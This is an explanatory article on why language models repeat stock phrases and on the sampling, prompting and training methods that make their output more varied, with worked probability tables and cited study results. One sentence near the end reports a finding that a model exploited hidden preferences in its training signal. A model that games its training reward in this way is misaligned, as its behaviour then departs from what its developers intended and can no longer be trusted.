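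A single request can call for both consistency and variety. Dhingra gives the example "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Every user should get the same facts about drugs and the same warnings about doses, but the answer should also cover a range of treatments. Wording can also vary without changing the content, just as two programs can contain different code and do exactly the same thing. Dhingra regards such surface variation as harmless for factual tasks.

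Repeating the same wording seems safest in medical instructions. "Take one tablet every 12 hours" and "take two tablets a day" may describe the same prescription, but a patient could follow the second by swallowing both tablets at breakfast. A patient who reads one wording on the packet and the other in a model's answer may also wonder whether the dose has changed.

Language lessons, which Dhingra doesn't discuss, need both consistency and variety. A learner who asks whether "do a mistake" is correct should get the same answer every time, and "make a mistake" should keep coming up, but in different sentences. A teacher might also want the model to choose either "boot" or "trunk" and use it for a whole lesson, then explain that some people use the other word.

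| Task | What should stay the same | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Whatever the user specified, and the narrator's voice within the story | Plot, images and phrasing from one story to the next |
| Medical instruction | Dose, timing and warnings, including their wording | The range of treatments, where several are suitable |
| Language lesson | What counts as correct, and the phrase being taught | Example sentences, subjects and, later, other ways to say the same thing |

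The same model has to do all three, and training it for one can make it worse at another. Dhingra cites evidence that safety training makes creative output more alike, and that suppressing uncertainty to improve accuracy can make writing less creative. The framework identifies such conflicts but offers no way to resolve them. A single setting for variety would be too low for the story or too high for the prescription.

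## How far can phrasing be varied without retraining the model?

Most people who use a chatbot can't retrain it, but anyone can reword a prompt, and developers who run a model themselves can change how the software samples each token. These methods require few resources, and a developer can use them for stories and turn them off for prescriptions. They are much better at removing known tics and varying a model's ideas than at changing its overall style.

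### Why a higher temperature doesn't help much

Raising the temperature can make a model's phrasing more varied because it evens out the probabilities of the possible next words. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes this as raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one, which has the same effect as dividing every logit by *T*. Suppose that only four words make sense after "Time is a", and that 10,000 wrong words share a total probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1.

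| Temperature | river | thief | weaver | candle | Any wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 21.0% | 12.0% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 53.6% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 42.1% | 20.9% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 63.2% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of "weaver" only from 12% to 14%, but it increases the chance of a wrong word from one in 1,000 to one in eight. Each wrong word remains very unlikely, but there are thousands of them, and a higher temperature increases the chances of the least likely words by the largest factor. If every word of a 100-word answer had the same chance of being wrong as this one, the chance of an answer with no mistakes would fall from 90% at a temperature of 1 to 30% at 1.2.

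One badly sampled word can ruin a sentence, but a new style requires different word choices throughout a text. Changing the sampling temperature can't produce those choices, because the most probable word at each point stays the most probable.

In two studies, changing the temperature had little effect on a model's style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect in either of two languages when the temperature changed from 0 to 1. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrote 1,000 documents at each of three temperatures between 0.3 and 1. A classifier became only slightly worse at recognising them as the temperature rose, and it relied on much the same features at each temperature.

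Temperatures above 1 add a little variety before the text becomes incoherent. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 990 ideas from GPT-4o fell into 22 categories at a temperature of 1 and 23 at 1.5. At 2.0 the output was often too garbled to sort. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the variety of its training text, but that its output still had a different distribution. Some recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, don't offer a temperature setting.

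How much raising the temperature helps also depends on a model's training. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared versions of a small OLMo 3 model by having a program judge which of two stories had a plot closer to a third. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, when one of the two stories came from the same model as the third, the program chose it 99.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 76.9% at 1.0. Raising the temperature hardly changed this rate for the versions that had also gone through preference training.

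Other methods increase variety more than raising the temperature does. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model reason in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a Llama model trained for variety produced much more of it at 0.8 than the ordinary version did at 1.2.

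### Changing which words the software can draw

Besides top-p, developers can use min-p, which keeps every word that is at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely one. If the most likely word is "river" at 60%, a min-p of 0.1 removes any word below 6%. XTC, short for "exclude top choices", removes likely words instead. When two or more words are above a threshold, it removes all of them except the least likely. Users normally set it to act on only some of the words in a text, chosen at random.

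The table applies each method to the same example. The temperature is 1 unless stated.

| Setting | river | thief | weaver | candle | Any wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 60.0% | 21.0% | 12.0% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 64.5% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p of 0.1 | 60.1% | 21.0% | 12.0% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Min-p of 0.1, temperature of 2 | 42.1% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
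| XTC with a 10% threshold, when it acts | 0% | 0% | 63.2% | 36.3% | 0.5% |

Top-p makes the wording less varied by removing "candle". At a temperature of 2, it gives little protection against wrong words, because the four good words have a combined probability of only 37% and the software would have to keep about 8,400 wrong words to reach 90%. Min-p still removes every wrong word at that temperature, because each is far less likely than "river". This makes high temperatures usable. In this example, the chance that two answers use the same word falls from 48% with top-p to 29% with min-p.

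Only XTC removes the most probable word. It doesn't remove "time" after "Once upon a", because no other word there is above the threshold. But it can't distinguish a cliché from the right answer. If a model gives "12" a probability of 70% and "8" 15% after "Take one tablet every", XTC removes "12" and changes the dose. It also makes errors five times as likely in the example, though applying min-p first would prevent that.

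### Banning words

Sampling settings apply to all words alike, so a user who only wants to avoid "tapestry" may prefer to ban it. The simplest ban sets a token's logit so low that the software never draws it. But many words consist of several tokens. To stop a model from writing "catatonic", the software has to ban its first token, "cat", and then the model can't write "category", "catalogue" or any other word that starts with that token. A ban on "heart hammered" would likewise rule out every use of "heart". Banning 2,000 patterns this way makes a model's writing unusable.

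People who can't change the software can put the ban in the prompt, but naming a word may backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small Qwen model 2,500 prompts that each had a natural one-word answer, such as "beans" after "Spill the", and told it not to use that word. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when it would otherwise have given the word less than 20% of the time, and in 44% when it would otherwise have given the word at least 80% of the time.

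Naming a word in order to ban it can make the model more likely to use it. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed and 13% of those where it worked. In most failures, the instruction did lower the word's probability, but not by enough. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also found that models can become more likely to mention something after being told not to, and that the effect was strongest when the prompt contained distracting text.

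These tests probably make bans on tics look less effective than they are. Rana's model had to avoid the one obvious answer, whereas a writer can nearly always do without "tapestry". *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an AI companion, Lita, whose instructions forbade poetic language and a list of particular words. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer in its messages than in diary-like entries it wrote without the ban. The two kinds of text differ in other ways, but such a large gap suggests the ban mostly worked.

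The poetic tone was harder to remove. Words related to sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita sent unprompted, compared with 3.5% of the participants' messages. Almost all the diary entries (99.5%) began with one of two stock phrases. The researchers first suspected the model's own habits, then found that the prompt had given both phrases as examples. A sample sentence added to a prompt to improve the style can become a new stock phrase in the same way.

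Banning some words can also make a model overuse others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. They measured repetition as the chance that two random characters from a model's stories share a name. When a prompt listed overused names to avoid, the models stopped using them and began to overuse other names. The models also made up more names, so the share that appear in civil registers fell by more than half.

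### The Antislop Sampler

The Antislop Sampler, built by the team that compiled the slop fingerprints, bans whole words and phrases without banning the tokens they begin with.

1. The model writes as usual, and the software stores the most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities.
2. The software compares the text so far with a list of banned words and phrases.
3. When it finds a complete match, it goes back to the token where the match begins.
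4. It lowers that token's probability.
5. It draws again from the stored tokens, and the model continues from the new one.

A model can therefore write "cat" and "category" freely. The software steps in only when "catatonic" is complete.

The user sets the strength of the ban, *s*, between 0 and 1:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10*s*)

At a strength of 1, the token becomes ten billion times less likely, which effectively bans it. A lower strength allows a word when nothing else fits. Suppose someone asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and after "The art of" the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 reduces "tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still a twentieth as likely, so a min-p of 0.1 excludes it, and the essay stays on its subject. In tests, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories, but the model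 could still use one when the prompt asked for it.

The sampler can also match sentence patterns. Given a set of patterns for "It's not X, it's Y", it removed every match from the output of a small Qwen model. But a model could still make the same empty contrast in a form the patterns don't cover. And since each new draw favours the model's next most likely choice, a long list of banned patterns could in principle lead a model to overuse other phrasings, as happened with the lists of names.

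With more than 8,000 banned patterns, the sampler caused no loss of rated quality, although a model gave the ratings and the developers recommend repeating them with people. The main drawback is speed, which fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000 because the software kept going back and trying again. The developers regard these as worst cases, since few users need such long lists and a better-integrated version would be faster. They have also trained models to avoid the patterns, which removes the delay.

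The sampler needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it suits developers who run their own models. Someone typing into a chatbot can't use it.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling needs only a prompt. The user asks for several answers at once, each with the probability that the model would give it, and then picks one. This example adapts the prompt that Zhang and colleagues published.

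> Write five different openings for my speech. Next to each, give the probability that you would have written it if I had asked for only one. Draw them at random from everything you might write, and leave out any with a probability of 0.10 or more.

Zhang and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model give the most typical response, so a request for one joke gets the best-known joke, while a request for several jokes with their probabilities gets a spread that should resemble the base model's. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities, the stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Models asked for one state at a time kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. The stated probabilities are text that the model writes and don't come from its logits.

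On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. With the post-trained Tulu 3 model, it recovered 66.8% of the diversity of the base model's poems, compared with 23.8% for ordinary requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the quality about the same overall. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones and lost less quality. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increases variety further, and the method can also be used with a higher temperature.

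Asking a model for several answers may matter more than asking it for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several. For stories, it came almost entirely from adding probabilities.

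*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. It tested models on simple questions with many correct answers and measured the share of those answers each model found in 100 attempts. GPT-4o found 92.8% when simply asked for many answers, 87.2% when probabilities were added to the same prompt, and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' own prompt. For a small Llama model, adding probabilities raised the share slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. Listing correct answers is a very different task from writing a story, so both results may hold.

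### Ideas or wording?

Zhang and colleagues' main results are about ideas more than wording. The 1.6- to 2.1-fold gain and the 66.8% both come from embeddings, which mostly reflect a text's content. The researchers measured wording separately, with a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and that score isn't part of either figure. The human ratings combine ideas and wording, because the instructions mentioned plot, style or the structure of a joke, depending on the task.

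In their sample stories, the three in which Elara vanished came from asking for one story at a time. With verbalized sampling, the same opening led to stories about an email from an old friend, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses at work. But two of these three use the well-known "not X, but Y" pattern. The star's end "wasn't a violent explosion, no supernova spectacle, just a gentle fade", and the DJ's music stops with "not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence". Verbalized sampling can therefore change a story's ideas without changing the house style, though three short samples can't show how often this happens.

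Some evidence suggests that verbalized sampling also makes wording more varied. When Zhang and colleagues had models play someone being persuaded to give to charity, the method increased the share of distinct one-, two- and three-word sequences, bringing it closer to the share in real conversations. But the models' language was still more complex than people's, so part of their register remained.

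People can also use the method to vary wording directly. *Lost in the Request* (2026) needed email requests rewritten in different styles, but the model kept reusing a stock opening when asked for one rewrite at a time. The paper switched to asking for six at once, each with a different way to frame the request. From the rewrites that passed its checks, it preferred the one whose opening words had been used least so far. This is a sensible recipe, though the paper doesn't report how much variety each part added.

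### Keeping count across answers

The count of used openings addresses a weakness of verbalized sampling, which has no memory between requests. If a million people each ask for five openings to a wedding speech, they may all get much the same five, so their speeches could still be very alike even though each person had a choice.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues built a running count into their method for naming characters. The model first writes a story with placeholders instead of names, then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. The software gives each name a score, which is its share of all the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the stories written so far, whichever is larger. It adds up the scores in each set and draws one:

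chance of choosing a set ∝ stated probability × exp(−λ × total score)

Here λ sets how strongly the software penalizes common names. Suppose a story has one character, and the model gives "Elara" a probability of 0.5 and "Marta" 0.2. Without the penalty, the software would choose Elara over Marta 71% of the time. If λ is 20, and a tenth of all characters so far have been named Elara and none Marta, it would choose Elara 25% of the time.

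Suggesting several sets of names without the count cut the chance of a shared name by 89% on average. With the count, the chance fell by 95%, from 7.3% to 0.4%. About as many of the names appeared in civil registers as before, so the models weren't just making up strange ones.

Software can replace a name without changing the rest of the sentence, but it can't replace a rhetorical contrast or a slogan as easily. Also, only the company running a chatbot could count phrases across all its users, and to do so it would have to keep some record of what the model had written in private chats.

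### Are these methods enough?

Jiang and colleagues concluded in the Hivemind study that companies need to change how they train models, partly because min-p gave disappointing results. With a min-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. With ordinary settings, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. If these figures are comparable, the new settings helped, but most answers were still very alike. Jiang and colleagues also objected that such methods leave users to choose the right settings. However, the current version of their paper treats methods applied at the time of use as an important part of the solution.

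Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p was a poor test. They cite an earlier reanalysis, led by Schaeffer, of human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. It found that min-p was no better than ordinary sampling for quality, diversity or the balance between them. If so, we can't infer anything about other methods from min-p's failure. They add that Jiang and colleagues never showed that retraining would work better.

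They then tested five rewordings of the request "Write a metaphor about" followed by a topic, collecting 50 answers from each of 15 models on 12 topics. One version just added the word "creative". Another told the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The most effective began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." They chose all five in advance, and each beat the plain request in 79.6% to 91.7% of 108 comparisons.

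The table shows the results for the poet prompt. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary. The effective number of ideas is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety.

| Measure | Plain request | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, answers from one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, answers from all 15 models | 43.7 | 120.2 |
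| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The first two increases are large, but the third could easily be chance. The strongest rewordings did reduce the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified, from 48% to about 35%. But they also doubled the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't assign to any idea, from 20% to around 40%, which makes both measures of ideas less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

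They point out that the increase in effective rank might reflect only more varied vocabulary and sentence structure. Even without new ideas, that variety is what someone who dislikes the house style wants. Counting tics in the same answers would show whether the phrasing did become more varied.

Prompts have done less to vary longer texts. Thennal D K and Hatzel had groups of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, take turns writing stories. Each model saw all the earlier stories by its group and had to write one as different from them as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but the models' plots were still much closer to one another than to human plots. A small model made these comparisons, and it had agreed with human judges 77% of the time.

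The two sides are therefore arguing about different claims. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that a prompt can make answers measurably more varied, which refutes the view that only retraining can help. Whether prompts can make models as varied as people remains unproven, and the story experiment suggests that simply asking a model to be different doesn't achieve this, at least for plots.

A company could add such an instruction to every request itself, so that users don't have to. But every user would then get answers in the voice of the same startling poet, and that voice could soon develop tics of its own.

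## Can a model be trained out of its favourite phrases?

Retraining changes a model's probabilities permanently, so nobody has to add a prompt to every request or wait while a sampler goes back and tries again. Training against a list of phrases removes most of them with little downside, at least in models small enough for outside researchers to retrain. Making a model vary its phrasing is harder, and most methods that reward variety have had a clearer effect on what a model writes about than on how it writes.

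### Training against a list

Paech and colleagues use the Antislop Sampler to produce training data. Whenever the sampler catches a banned phrase, it records the token that began the phrase and the tokens that the model could plausibly have written instead. Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), works on that single choice. An example has three parts:

- the text so far, which is a request for a story followed by "Once upon a time, Princess"
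- one rejected token, "Elara"
- several accepted tokens, "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

The model strongly prefers "Elara" here, so training has to change the logits a lot, and large changes can easily damage the rest of the model's writing. FTPO therefore adds up three penalties and adjusts the model to make the total, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = preference penalty + λ₁ × drift of the listed tokens + λ₂ × drift of all other tokens

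The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily each kind of drift counts. The preference penalty depends on each accepted token's lead, Δ, which is its logit minus the logit of "Elara". It is a weighted average over the accepted tokens, where each one has:

penalty = ln(1 + exp(*m* − Δ))

weight = (*m* − Δ) ÷ *m*, limited to between 0 and 1

Here *m* is the margin by which an accepted token should win. With the default margin of 2, the penalty for "Freya" shrinks as follows.

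| Freya's lead over Elara | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.02 | 1 |
| 0 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 0.69 or less | 0 |

A lead of 2 makes "Freya" about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara". The weight is then zero, so training stops pushing.

The drift penalties keep logits near their original values. For tokens that aren't in the example, the penalty is the average squared change in the logit. For "Elara" and the accepted names, only changes beyond a small allowance count. Paech and colleagues penalise changes in logits rather than probabilities because probabilities have to add up to one. If "Elara" falls from 60% to 1%, other probabilities must rise even if their logits don't change, and a penalty on probabilities would discourage those harmless rises.

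Removing either safeguard made the model's writing worse. When Paech and colleagues effectively removed the cut-off at the margin, gemma-3-12b's writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100 and the model began repeating single words. When they removed the drift penalty on the listed tokens, the score fell to 39.7. Making the penalty eight times stronger preserved quality, but training then removed only 56% of the banned patterns instead of 85%.

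### FTPO and direct preference optimization

Developers often train on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It takes a preferred and a rejected answer and minimises:

loss = −ln σ(β × (change in ln *p* for the preferred answer − change in ln *p* for the rejected answer))

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives an answer, and each change is measured from the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Because only the difference between the two changes matters, DPO can make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. However large the difference becomes, increasing it still lowers the loss.

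Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with both methods on the same data. GPT-5 graded ordinary stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded long ones of about 30,000 tokens. The last column shows vocabulary variety, with the original model set at 100.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Banned patterns removed | Quality | Quality, long stories | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
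| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO never lowered the score for ordinary stories by more than 1%. Paech and colleagues report that DPO lowered it by 6 to 15 points, although the drop calculated from the scores in their table is 5 to 13.

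The table is somewhat unfair to DPO, because a β of 0.1 lets the model drift a long way from the original. In a separate test with 1,000 banned patterns, raising β to 1 kept DPO's loss of quality below 1%, and DPO still removed 75% of the patterns. FTPO still did better, removing 94%.

FTPO removed 89% of banned patterns from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested. Llama began to repeat itself in long stories unless the researchers trained only its final layer. No people graded the stories, and the grading instructions for ordinary stories focus on grammar, coherence and repetition, so a dull but tidy story could score well.

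### What replaces Elara?

Removing banned phrases doesn't necessarily make a model's writing more varied. Suppose a model names its princess Elara 60% of the time, Freya 20%, Nadia 10%, and Isolde and Madelyne 5% each. In one of Paech and colleagues' runs, the logits of rejected tokens fell by 3.93 on average and those of accepted tokens rose by 1.23. If Elara's logit fell and the other names' logits rose by these amounts, Elara's share would drop to less than 1%, but Freya's would rise to 50%. The chance that two stories give the princess the same name would fall only from 42% to 34%.

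FTPO offers some protection because it keeps pushing up the accepted names that are furthest behind until each leads Elara by the required margin. But the loss doesn't reward an even spread among those names.

Paech and colleagues evidently expected new overused phrases to replace the banned ones. Their software can repeat the whole process, and according to a comment in its settings, extra rounds "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned". However, the settings they published for the 2,000-pattern list add no new patterns after the first round, and the removal rates count only patterns already on the list.

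The best evidence that new tics didn't replace the old ones comes from slop fingerprints. Paech and colleagues compiled a new fingerprint for gemma-3-12b after FTPO, and it was closer to human authors' fingerprints than that of any other model tested. Strong new tics would probably have kept it further away. But the comparison uses only the ranking of overused words and phrases, so it doesn't measure how often the model uses its new favourites.

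Models released by companies have lost some tics and gained others. GPT-5 removes "delve" from abstracts more often than it adds it, but recent models have started pairing inanimate subjects with verbs that need a living subject. We don't know whether suppressing the old habits produced any of the new ones.

### Preferring answers that are rare but good

Some methods don't need a list of phrases. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's formula but change the answers it compares. Ordinary DPO typically prefers the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Their version, DivPO, chooses each pair differently:

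1. The model writes many answers to one request, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form a good group, and those near the bottom form a poor group.
3. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the good group.
4. The rejected answer is the most common one in the poor group.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses rarer words than the other answers, or if another model rates it the most different. Widening the two groups increases variety but usually lowers quality somewhat.

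Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. They then measured variety by counting the different names, cities and jobs as a share of all valid answers. The original model averaged 24%. Training on its own latest answers lowered the average to 9% with direct preference optimization (DPO) and raised it to 54% with diverse preference optimization (DivPO), more than six times the DPO figure. The paper reports the difference between the two methods as a 45.6% gain, but the figure is in percentage points.

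The paper's other main result, a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", comes from asking models for five keywords for a story. In full stories, DivPO's advantage over DPO at the same setting was much smaller, with an average of 814 different words compared with 708. The original Llama wrote all these stories from the keywords, so the experiment tested whether DivPO produced more varied ideas, not whether it changed a model's prose.

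Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, use ordinary pairs but make some count more than others:

loss for a pair = δ × DPO loss

The weight δ reflects how far the preferred story is, on average, from the other stories written for the same prompt. Chung and colleagues rescale the weights so that the most typical story gets 0 and the average is 1. Four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 would get weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, so the model would learn most from the most unusual story that readers preferred. The stories came from a Reddit writing forum, where readers' votes decided which of two stories was better.

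Unlike most such methods, this one can reward variety of style directly. Chung and colleagues measured the distance between texts in both meaning and style. For style, they used embeddings trained to tell whether the same person wrote two texts. When training combined both distances, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model came close to the human stories in variety of meaning and slightly less close in variety of style.

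Four GPT-4o stories for the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now" were all about a new leader's self-doubt. The retrained model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear who becomes king. These stories are clearly more varied, but at least two of them seem unrelated to the prompt.

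Five of the paper's own authors compared summaries of stories by the retrained model and GPT-4o, without knowing which model had written which. They always found the retrained model's stories more diverse, and they found its best story better in 68% of comparisons and worse in 24%. They couldn't judge style because they read summaries.

Much of the improvement came from the human stories rather than the weighting. Llama was already more varied than GPT-4o after ordinary DPO on the same data. Evaluators comparing the weighted and ordinary versions found the weighted one more diverse in 62% of cases and less diverse in 26%.

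### Rewarding variety within a group

Newer methods use reinforcement learning and score each answer against others to the same request. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a classifier groups the answers by meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If only two of four answers share a meaning, each of those two scores 2/3 because it differs from two of the other three. The reward multiplies this score by the answer's quality score, so a bad answer gains little from being different.

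*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to answer in several numbered roles. The instruction "You are role 3" doesn't describe the role, so the model has to work out for itself how role 3 should differ from the rest. Six roles answer each request, and every answer receives:

reward = quality + gate × distance from the most similar other answer − penalties

Weights set how much quality and distance count. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request, and 0 otherwise. The penalties are for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting. Someone who wants a single ordinary answer can leave out the role.

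When asked 100 times to "Name a shade of blue", the original Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades and the retrained model named 40. On open-ended chat requests, the average distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. The model's average score on seven tests of general ability also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. When training rewarded variety alone, without the gate, the answers became even more varied, but accuracy collapsed when the model used the roles.

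In one of the paper's examples, training seems to have replaced one habit with another. Asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The role that still chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* mentioned "racial injustice, moral growth, and empathy", the same phrase that appeared in three of the original answers. A single example can't show how common this is, but a measure of distance between answers could easily miss both the similar titles and the repeated phrase.

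*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* describes DivLM, which rewards variety in story features that a reader could identify. The model writes ten stories for each prompt, and another model labels each one by genre, tone, and whether it relies mainly on description, action or dialogue. A story that passes a quality check gets a higher reward when the ten stories are spread evenly across these categories and when the names in it don't appear in the others.

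The researchers also tried rewarding only the distance between embeddings. The stories were about as far apart in meaning as with the full reward, but their mix of description, action and dialogue varied less than in the original model's stories. This was presumably because it was easier for the model to change a story's subject than the way it was told.

Human raters gave DivLM's stories 3.9 out of 5 for diversity and 4.0 for quality. A Llama model that the DivLM researchers retrained with Chung and colleagues' method scored 3.0 and 1.8, and only 1.7% of its stories were complete. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison with GPT-4o. Chung and colleagues' evaluators read summaries, which could hide that a story broke off. The DivLM researchers also used different data and had less reason to tune a rival method carefully.

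None of these experiments counted tics. A model could write comedies, tragedies and detective stories with "voice barely above a whisper" in every one, and DivLM's reward wouldn't penalise the repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* similarly criticises methods designed to preserve variety during post-training. The workshop paper found that a model trained with them still settled on a few emotional arcs and a few ways to open a story. A preliminary analysis attributed this to hidden preferences in the training signal that the model had learned to exploit.

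### Learning from human prose

Human writing is one source of variety. Before reinforcement learning, DivLM trains a base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, mostly from published books. A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions. To add that skill, the researchers subtract the base model's numerical weights from those of the ordinary assistant and add 60% of the difference to the newly trained model. Adding all of it would also have carried over much of the assistant's sameness.

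Training on the fiction made Llama's stories more varied, but the share that were complete fell from 73% to 11%. Reinforcement learning then raised that share to 98.5%. Without the fiction, reinforcement learning improved the average diversity reward by 18%, compared with 87% for the full method. This is good evidence that a model needs varied material before a reward for variety can increase variety much. Even with the full method, the average distance between the model's stories was only 76% of the distance between human stories, up from 42% for the original model.

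Training a model to imitate human text doesn't reliably give it a human style. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, a May 2026 blog post, a developer who writes as Rosmine used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen3 models to imitate 185,000 web documents. At a temperature of 0.7, 53% of the largest model's texts had three consecutive sentences starting with the same word, compared with 17% of human texts. At a temperature of 1, the share fell to 16%, but 36% of the model's texts contained stray non-English characters.

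SFT teaches a model to predict one human text at a time. Rosmine's alternative, Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT), trains the model so that its texts as a collection resemble the human collection. The post's main measure of the match is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity between human texts + average similarity between model texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model text

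Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 between human texts, 0.9 between model texts, and 0.6 between a human text and a model text. The result is 0.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.2. If the two collections had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and the result would be zero. A model can therefore do badly because its texts are too much alike, even if each one could pass as human.

For the model with 14 billion parameters, DFT reduced MMD from 0.037 to 0.018, which Rosmine reports as a 49% improvement. The baseline was strong, since it used whichever SFT settings gave the best score on each measure. But MMD uses embeddings and mostly reflects content. Word frequencies matched only slightly better for this model and slightly worse for the smallest one.

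Other measures suggest that the phrasing changed. DFT's texts for different prompts shared about as many short runs of words as human texts did. In 19% of DFT's texts, three consecutive sentences started with the same word, which is close to the human rate. However, 8% of the texts still contained stray characters.

Rosmine also looked for new tics by comparing how often DFT and people used each token. Human texts on different subjects differ in vocabulary too, so the post compares two sets of human texts in the same way. DFT's most overused token was "file", with a relative difference of 5.7, but "file" also topped the comparison between human texts, at 4.1. GPT-5's most overused token was "corridors", at 45.2.

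This is the most direct test for replacement tics among these studies, and it found none. But it covers only single tokens that appear in at least 2% of the model's responses, so it can't detect a construction like "It's not X, it's Y". The prompts also specified whether em dashes were allowed, and most supplied an outline with the facts and quotations to use, which leaves a model less room for its own habits. Rosmine acknowledges that DFT's word frequencies don't yet pass a full statistical test of whether they match people's.

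All of this comes from one author, Rosmine, who offers to train other people's models with DFT but hasn't published the algorithm, so nobody else can repeat the training. Rosmine did publish a demonstration model, so outsiders can check the quality of its writing but not the explanation for it.

### Would this work on the largest models?

None of these experiments retrained a frontier model. The largest model in the FTPO experiments had 70 billion parameters, and the models retrained with DivPO, MoDA, DivLM and DFT had 14 billion or fewer. OpenAI's goblin repairs are the closest example, but the company gave no figures for a retrained model.

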